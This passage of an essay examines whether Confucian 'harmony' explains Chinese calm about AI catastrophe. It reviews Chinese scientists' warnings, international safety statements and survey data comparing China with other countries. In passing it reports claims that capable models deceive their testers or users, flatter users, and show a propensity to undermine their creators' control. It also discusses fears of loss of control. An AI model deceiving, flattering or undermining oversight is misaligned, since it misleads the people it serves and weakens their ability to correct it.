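Zeng was among the first Chinese scientists to sign international warnings about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That May he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatories at the time. The three Chinese experts among them were Zeng and two Tsinghua professors, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. The Center's list also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor at a technical institute in Beijing.

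In July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. The two expert speakers were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic. Clark talked about misuse, unpredictable systems and the power of private companies. According to the verbatim record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), it was Zeng who raised human extinction, offering his "personal view" that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of it.

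Zeng gave different reasons for his near-term and long-term warnings. Near-term AI could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what humans, life and death are. In the long term, people have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans, and finding a solution may take decades. The near-term warning contradicts Zhao, who thinks people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. Zeng's example of the delivery software suggests that Zhao is too confident.

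Zeng also told the Council about a boy who had asked whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save the earth from an asteroid. Zeng thought the idea very risky but liked that it used AI to solve a problem for humankind. The question is also awkward for Zhao, since *shengsheng* would presumably forbid the bomb but require deflecting the asteroid.

Zeng had spent years promoting harmony, but he doesn't use the word in the record of his speech or in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which consists of excerpts from an interview with a People's Daily commentator. In the interview, he asks what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent" and argues that it is better to slow down than to risk something irreversible. He also praises the government's AI initiative. The state newspaper published his views with a disclaimer, so people in China can evidently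 read a warning about superintelligence without turning to foreign websites.

Some quotations make Zeng sound gloomier than he is. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence, collected statements to show that Chinese leaders and experts are willing to cooperate. It quotes Zeng as telling an interviewer in 2024 that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. He goes on to mention a fight over resources and a threat to human survival, but he attributes these ideas to "many people". His speech to the Security Council is clearer evidence of his own concern.

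### Other scientists and joint statements

Zeng has a good deal of company. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three others who have received less attention abroad:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. He hoped that humanity would merge into something more magnificent, but added that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. He signed the 2023 pause letter and later argued for building stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. His academy has not produced much safety research.
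- Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.
- Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once they were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security.

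These men disagree about how bad things could get. Huang seems at least as excited as he is afraid, and Zhang Bo was talking mainly about bias and deepfakes, which this report doesn't count as catastrophes. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, has been blunter. MIRI reports that in 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and called for attention to "existential risks".

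Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Participants in the first dialogue, in October 2023, called for global action to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In March 2024 they met in Beijing, where the policy adviser Xue Lan helped draft a statement on red lines for AI, according to Bit Wise's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024). Zeng signed the statements at both meetings and again in Venice later that year. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, according to FAR AI's list, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

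The wording has become more specific over time, though not steadily. In Venice, the signatories warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic, but Futurism found them fairly vague about how this would happen. The dialogues' *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes the 2025 Shanghai statement, in which Yao, Zhang and others declared that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a narrower concern at the fifth meeting. The signatories expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and feared that biological misuse would soon follow. They mentioned loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

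In October 2025, signatories of the most demanding statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support, according to the text in Asia Times. Zhao proposed a similar ban in 2020, but his has no end date. The Future of Life Institute, the American organization that released the statement, names Yao among almost 65,000 signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory.

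In late April 2026, Xue and Zeng joined two American researchers at a Capitol Hill event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University (2026) says the four jointly warned about existential risks. Zeng said at the event that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

In June, WIRED published an article by a journalist who had just attended a large AI conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. The programme included sessions on recursive self-improvement, in which models keep getting better by rewriting their own code. The headline, *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, contradicts the picture of Chinese calm. But "freaking out" is a journalist's phrase, and it could refer to fears of anything from cyberattacks to extinction.

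### What a rapid change can show

Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers and public warnings from Chinese experts both rose too fast for a stable tradition to explain. In May 2023, Chinese experts made up less than 1% of the signatories of the best-known warning about extinction. Within three years, Chinese scientists had co-founded a series of international meetings on the subject, endorsed a ban on superintelligence and warned an audience on Capitol Hill. Progress in AI explains the change far better, since models that deceive their testers appeared only after 2019.

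Between 2020 and 2025, Zeng went from presenting slides about humans and AI as partners to warning diplomats about extinction. He believed in harmony between humans and AI in both years, so losing that belief doesn't explain why he became more blunt.

The evidence has some weaknesses. A few people account for much of it, and five statements signed by Andrew Yao are evidence of only one scientist's fear. Some of the fear also predates the recent AI boom. Zhao's essay came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and the 2019 Beijing AI Principles already included a call for research on the risks of superintelligence. Whether and when a scientist signs a statement also depends on more than fear. He may have worried for years and signed only when a colleague invited him, or when he judged that the government wouldn't mind.

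The argument is also consistent with a weaker claim, that Confucian culture keeps alarm lower in China than in the West even as alarm rises in both. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much Chinese and Western scientists' fears rose in response to the same news and check whether the gap between them remained.

### Whether these scientists speak for anyone else

Defenders of the harmony explanation can reply that people like Zeng and Yao are unusual. They attend the same meetings and read the same papers as Western scientists, and may have picked up the same fears. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists his positions on expert groups at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, as well as on Chinese government committees. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about safety largely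 to join a global class of visionaries.

Western arguments about AI catastrophe also persuade some thinkers in China. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes his case without mentioning Confucius. He draws instead on the example of a chatbot that learns to flatter its users, the Western literature on humanity's long-term future, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within three decades.

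Not everyone who builds AI in China is alarmed. Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed the 2023 extinction statement when he ran the Chinese business of the electronics company HTC, visited Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. He reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though it is getting more attention at some safety institutions. If engineers at the leading laboratories aren't worried, the general public may not be either.

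So we can't infer the public's views from the scientists' views. But this reply also weakens the harmony explanation. Yao and Zeng have had at least as much chance as anyone to absorb Chinese ideas about harmony, and Zeng has written about them at length. If a few years of hearing arguments and watching the technology improve were enough to frighten them, those ideas do little to prevent fear. The public may be calm only because fewer of them have heard the arguments.

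The Chinese public is starting to hear warnings of AI catastrophe. Chinese media outlets quickly translate interviews with people such as Bengio and Russell, according to Bit Wise, and most of the statements that Logogram collected were in Chinese, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences. As these warnings spread, the public should stay calm if harmony is what keeps people calm, but should grow more afraid if most people have just not been paying attention.

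## What surveys show about Chinese attitudes

International surveys clearly show that Chinese people are more optimistic about AI than Americans are. The evidence that they are less afraid of AI catastrophe is much weaker, because pollsters mostly ask about products, benefits and general feelings. The studies that come closest to asking about extinction or loss of control covered elite students and a few dozen acquaintances of the researchers.

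### The optimism gap

The most quoted figures come from Ipsos, a polling company that asks adults in about thirty countries whether AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". *Public Opinion* (2025), the chapter on attitudes in Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that 83% of Chinese respondents agreed in 2024, compared with 39% of Americans.

The gap already existed two years earlier. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite Ipsos figures from January 2022 of 78% in China and 35% in the United States. The gap was therefore 43 points before ChatGPT came out and 44 points afterwards. We would expect a gap this steady from a slow-moving cause such as culture, but China's political system also changed little in those two years.

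The 2026 Index uses newer answers, which Ipsos collected from 23,216 adults in March and April 2025. Zilan Qian's essay in Asterisk gives the Index's figures as more than 85% for China and less than 45% for the United States. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not have included them in its own reports, which would make them hard for outsiders to check. Since 2022, agreement has risen by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, slightly more than the 9 in China, though Europeans are still less optimistic.

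The New York Times quoted the other familiar pair of figures, 69% and 35%, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. They come from a survey that the accounting firm KPMG ran with the University of Melbourne. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries took part between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) also measured emotions, which bear more directly on the harmony explanation. More than 80% of Chinese respondents felt at least moderately optimistic and excited about AI, and 43% felt at least moderately worried. China was one of only three countries, out of 47, where fewer than half of respondents were worried, so the calm in Chinese responses doesn't come only from the question about benefits.

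### Why optimism is not the same as low fear

People who tell Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks may still fear a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, but otherwise expects cheaper medicine and shorter queues, could truthfully give that answer. Most respondents probably have everyday uses in mind. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide.

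Even within one survey, Chinese respondents can look relaxed or anxious about AI depending on the question. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG's short summary of the Chinese results, reports that only 10% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But 67% were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and 43% described themselves as worried. About half had already experienced or seen a bad outcome, most commonly AI getting something wrong.

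Americans' more negative answers may also have little to do with catastrophe. According to Stanford HAI, 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and only 31% trust their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share in any country that Ipsos surveyed. Americans who fear for their jobs and distrust their government have enough reason to say that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, even if they dismiss the risk of extinction.

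At least one study measured acceptance and fear of AI separately. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sindermann and colleagues compared German and Chinese samples in 2022 and found that the Chinese were more accepting of AI, but that the two groups did not differ in how much they feared it. If that result is typical, the well-known gap in attitudes is mostly a difference in enthusiasm, and the harmony explanation's first claim, that Chinese people fear AI catastrophe less, needs separate evidence.

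Some fears about AI are more common in China than in the United States among older adults. S&P Global (2026) found that 55% of Chinese adults aged 55 and over agreed that AI could eliminate their jobs, compared with 35% of Americans of that age. Chinese adults under 35 felt less threatened than Americans of the same age, and only 9% of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed that AI could eliminate their jobs.

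Someone who is 58 today was in their late twenties or early thirties during the mass layoffs of the 1990s, so the older group's answers fit Qian's account well. The younger group's answers are hard to square with the argument that rising living standards made people calm, because young people have seen the least of that rise. They fit a simple Confucian account no better, unless people in their twenties have absorbed more of the tradition than their parents. All the respondents were asked about jobs, not about AI catastrophe.

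### What elite students said about extinction

In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students about extinction, about half of them from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University. They recruited the students through each university's private online forum and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Most of the questions came from American polls, mainly an April 2023 survey of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. The students were as optimistic about AI as other Chinese respondents, with 80% agreeing that it would do more good than harm and 7% disagreeing.

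When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them an almost identical question, so the ranking shows no difference between the countries. It also doesn't measure how afraid the students were. A student who thought there was a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone would still put it last if she thought each of the other causes was likelier.

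The best support for the claim that Chinese people fear AI less comes from a separate question. When asked whether AI could threaten the human race, 17% of the students agreed, 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li took the question from a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 17% called human extinction from AI very likely and another 27% somewhat likely. So 44% of the Americans took the danger seriously, compared with 17% of the Chinese students.

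That difference is large, but nationality may not explain all of it. The students were young, highly educated and about 60% male, while the Americans were adults of all ages. Among the students, men were more optimistic about AI than women. The two groups also chose between different answers, and agreeing that something could be a threat is not quite the same as calling it somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates from Americans when it asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years, so the wording matters a good deal. Students at Stanford or MIT would have made a fairer comparison.

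Corvino and Li also asked how much the students worried about the effects AI could have on their lives, using the exact wording of the American poll. In the United States, 72% had said they worried little or not at all. Only 49% of the Chinese students gave answers that Corvino and Li classed as unworried, and 31% said they were worried. These elite students were therefore less likely than American adults to expect extinction but more likely to worry about AI in daily life. If a belief in harmony with machines explained their views, it should presumably have eased their worries about daily life first.

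The survey also gives some evidence on a question Bing Song's account left open, whether calm people doubt that superintelligence will arrive or are comfortable with it. Half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and 33% thought it would not. Among Americans, 67% had called AI surpassing humans at least moderately likely. So part of the students' calm about extinction probably comes from doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

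Doubt can't explain all of it, though. If 50% of the students expected AI to surpass humans and 64% denied that it was a threat to humanity, at least 14% must have given both answers, since the two figures add up to 114%. The true share could be anywhere from 14% to 50%, and Corvino and Li don't report it. The harmony explanation is about these students, who expect superior machines but aren't afraid of them. It would be useful to count them and ask them why. Some might talk about companionship with machines, and others might just trust engineers.

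The students took extinction more seriously when they compared it with other problems caused by AI. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27% of first-choice votes, and existential risk came second. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, existential risk came third, just behind misinformation and ahead of inequality and bias. This is compatible with ranking AI last among the causes of extinction, because a student can think AI is the least likely of them to end humanity and still consider extinction one of the worst things AI could do.

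Of the students, 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, but only 35% supported a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% of Americans supported a pause. However, a worldwide pause would have frozen an American lead, so a Chinese student could oppose one and still worry about extinction. A poll of Chinese respondents by Yi Zeng's research centre in Beijing found a similar pattern. About 27% supported pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, while 91% wanted compulsory ethics and safety rules for large models that serve the public.

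The students gave these answers in April 2024, before many of the Chinese scientists' warnings and before AI systems started proving famous conjectures. Asking the same questions at the same two universities today would directly test whether students are still as calm.

### Germans and Chinese on losing control

The study by Brauner and colleagues is much smaller, but it includes statements about what would make AI a partner or a rival. They asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany about 71 things that AI might do or become within ten years. For each statement, people rated how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

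On average, the Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (+4 vs. +18) and more benefit (+22 vs. +7), and felt much more positive overall (+20 vs. −12). The table shows the six statements most relevant to the harmony explanation, with the Chinese average first in each pair.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a family member | 0 / −13 | −4 / 0 | +20 / −13 |
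| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | +5 / +56 | −33 / −22 | +62 / +11 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | +6 / +6 | −33 / +6 | +56 / +22 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +7 / +39 | +40 / +15 | −7 / +10 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 / 0 | +7 / +70 | −4 / −67 |
| destroys humanity | −19 / −54 | +14 / −21 | −5 / −38 |

The first row shows that the Chinese participants quite liked the idea of AI as a family member and the Germans didn't, which seems to support the harmony explanation. But on average, the Chinese participants liked the idea of a permanently subordinate AI far more than the idea of AI as family.

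Participants were also very happy about AI talking to elderly people, the use that alarmed the Confucian philosophers. Either they hadn't absorbed Confucian ideas about what children owe their parents, or they had and thought a talking machine would help. Both possibilities make it harder to predict people's feelings about AI from Confucian texts.

The last three rows only partly fit the harmony explanation. As it predicts, the Chinese participants were far calmer than the Germans about AI that humans can't control. But they saw more risk than the Germans did in AI that is smarter than humans, and felt worse about it. They also thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity than the Germans did, though still unlikely. Someone who saw superior machines as natural companions should have been most relaxed about the statement on intelligence.

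None of these averages is very reliable. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about a dozen people from each country rated each one. The six answer boxes are 40 points apart on the converted scale, so if half of those dozen people had ticked the next box up, the average would have risen by 20 points. The Germans' ratings also imply that the destruction of humanity would pose a fairly low risk to them personally, which suggests that some people misread the question or didn't take it seriously. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements and base their conclusions on the averages across all 71.

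### Looking for the cause

Even a well-established difference in fear wouldn't show that Confucian ideas caused it. To show that, researchers need to measure those ideas in individual people, for example by asking how much they define themselves through their family and how much they value agreement over frankness. Neither Ipsos nor the Melbourne team reports doing this, and Corvino and Li didn't try. Brauner and colleagues used country of origin as a stand-in for culture and suggest that future studies measure cultural values directly.

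In Brauner and colleagues' survey, the Chinese participants felt slightly positive about AI even when they rated a statement as neither risky nor useful, while the Germans felt slightly negative. Ratings of risk and benefit also explained less of the Chinese participants' overall feelings than of the Germans', so something else was making the Chinese more positive. Harmony is one possible explanation. Brauner and colleagues instead suggest trust in the government, because several earlier studies found that people who trust their government more are also more positive about AI. They didn't measure belief in harmony or trust in the government.

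Sai Wang (2025) came closer to testing this explanation with a survey of 20 countries, which Brauner and colleagues summarise. Wang included the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate national cultures on qualities such as individualism. Attitudes to AI depended mainly on respondents' personal characteristics. Men, younger people and those with more education were more positive, and age and education apparently predict a person's view of AI better than their country's culture does. But Hofstede's scores describe whole countries and don't measure Confucian belief, so Wang's result doesn't rule out an effect of harmony ethics.

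Two psychological studies are more favourable to the harmony explanation. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents about their ideal AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to feel connected to it, than European Americans did. Ge and colleagues relate this to different models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as part of a web of relations, an idea similar to relational personhood.

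If Chinese people care less about controlling AI, they might also be less upset by the thought of losing control, and the German comparison found that they were. This is probably the best evidence that ideas about relations affect Chinese attitudes to AI, but it falls well short of showing that Confucian harmony ethics explains Chinese views on AI catastrophe. Ge and colleagues asked about an ideal AI, and someone who would give up control over a perfect assistant may feel differently about one that lies. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, so people can evidently want connection with AI without a Confucian background.

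Folk and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, found that students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than students with a European background did. Adults in China and Japan were also warmer towards chatbots than adults in the United States. Folk and colleagues measured the tendency to see human qualities in technology as a possible cause, and it statistically accounted for the difference. That tendency seems closer to the Shinto and Buddhist beliefs about spirits in objects that Danit Gal described than to anything in the Analects.

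Japan also shows why warmth towards chatbots is poor evidence that people are calm about AI. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of Japanese respondents were worried about AI and only 37% were excited.

There is also some evidence on the rival explanations. According to Brauner and colleagues, a 2019 study by Cui and Wu found that Chinese people who used more media saw greater benefits in AI, but it found no link between media use and the risks they saw. If state media make people calmer, it may be by promoting AI's benefits rather than by hiding its dangers. The link between media use and perceived benefits was weaker among people who felt that AI affected them personally, as one would expect if they could draw on their own experience.

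### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

Comparing countries is a cruder test, but it doesn't require asking people about Confucian beliefs. If Confucian ideas explain optimism about AI, Singapore (where about three-quarters of citizens are of Chinese descent), Japan and South Korea should resemble China, and India should not.

The table shows each country's rank out of 47 for how many people felt optimistic about AI, according to the Melbourne researchers. The last column shows the share of people who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, from the 2025 Ipsos survey as reported by Stanford HAI.

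| Country | Place for optimism, out of 47 | Trust their government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 65% |
| China | 2 | not listed |
| Singapore | 21 | 81% |
| South Korea | 24 | 46% |
| United States | 40 | 31% |
| Japan | 43 | 32% |

Countries with a Confucian heritage range from near the top to near the bottom in optimism about AI, and the most optimistic country has no such heritage. Nigeria came third, just behind China. In the Ipsos survey, China and Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, had the highest levels of excitement. A Confucian heritage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for optimism about AI.

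Older surveys, conducted before ChatGPT's release, fit the harmony explanation better. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 20 places in 2019 and 2020, about two-thirds or more of the people in Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan said AI had been good for society. India's figure was about the same, however, so the pattern was Asian rather than specifically Confucian. Taiwan's result suggests that favorable views of AI there did not depend on Chinese Communist Party messaging.

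Japan has changed the most since then. Fung and Etienne described the Japanese as fairly optimistic in 2021, but between 2022 and 2024 the share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 43% to 21%. In South Korea, the share who felt excited about AI rose from 57% to 75%, the only increase among the 17 countries surveyed in both years. Japan and South Korea have much the same classics but diverged sharply within two years, so the cause must be something that can change quickly.

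Economic development fits the overall pattern better than Confucian harmony ethics does. The Melbourne researchers found that 82% of people in emerging economies were optimistic about AI and 56% were worried. In advanced economies, optimism and worry were about equally common, at 61% to 64%. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which excitement was the main feeling in India, Brazil and Nigeria, and worry was the main feeling in the United States, Canada and Australia. The Melbourne researchers suggest that AI seems more useful where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors.

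These results support the argument that people are optimistic about technology when it has visibly improved their lives. Trust in government seems to matter too, since it is high in India and Singapore and very low in Japan and the United States. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Singaporeans trust their government most and are only moderately optimistic about AI. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said existing safeguards were sufficient, but only 49% were aware of any AI laws or policies in their country, so at least some of that confidence must rest on trust rather than knowledge of the rules.

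Comparing national averages cannot rule out that countries are optimistic for different reasons, with Indians hopeful because of economic growth and Chinese people because of Confucian ethics. But China is also growing fast, and most of its people say they trust AI, so it is hard to see what Confucian ethics would add to the explanation.

Optimism about AI also does little to prevent worry about it. In India, the share of people who said AI makes them nervous rose by 14 points in the year to 2025, more than in any other country in the Ipsos survey, while the share who said it excites them rose by 2 points. Nervousness could rise similarly in China without much effect on the figures journalists usually quote.

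### Who answers, and how freely

The large surveys probably overstate Chinese enthusiasm for AI. In the Melbourne survey, 93% of Chinese employees said they intentionally used AI at work, which is hard to believe of a workforce that includes so many farmers, builders and delivery riders. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys of this kind can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The researchers reply that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. Those adjustments help, but they can't recover the views of people who never fill in online questionnaires.

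Samples in India and Nigeria have the same weakness, so it may not distort comparisons among emerging economies very much. It matters more for comparisons with the United States, where a larger share of the population is online, so a panel can better represent the whole country.

Translation and rating scales cause smaller problems. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Corvino and Li couldn't translate the phrase literally and used "frontier AI" (*qianyan rengong zhineng* 前沿人工智能), which might suggest only the newest chatbot. People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In the German comparison, the Chinese averages for overall feeling ran from −50 to +71, and the German ones from −100 to +75. The Chinese participants may have felt less strongly, or they may have been more reluctant to choose extreme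 ratings.

Chinese respondents may also hide their views. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and a cautious student might have suspected that someone would connect the ID to the answers. Corvino and Li say that this problem was hard to control for. The majority view matched the government's on the two questions they consider the most political, which were about government regulation and cooperation with the United States.

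Other signs suggest that the students were fairly frank. In an online discussion of the *Survey*, one of the two researchers recalled that none of the students they dealt with seemed worried about filling it in, and that most were amused because private surveys are so rare in China. Better evidence is that the students chose surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, in a country whose government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Students willing to say this in a survey would have had little reason to hide a fear of runaway machines, which officials have described in public.
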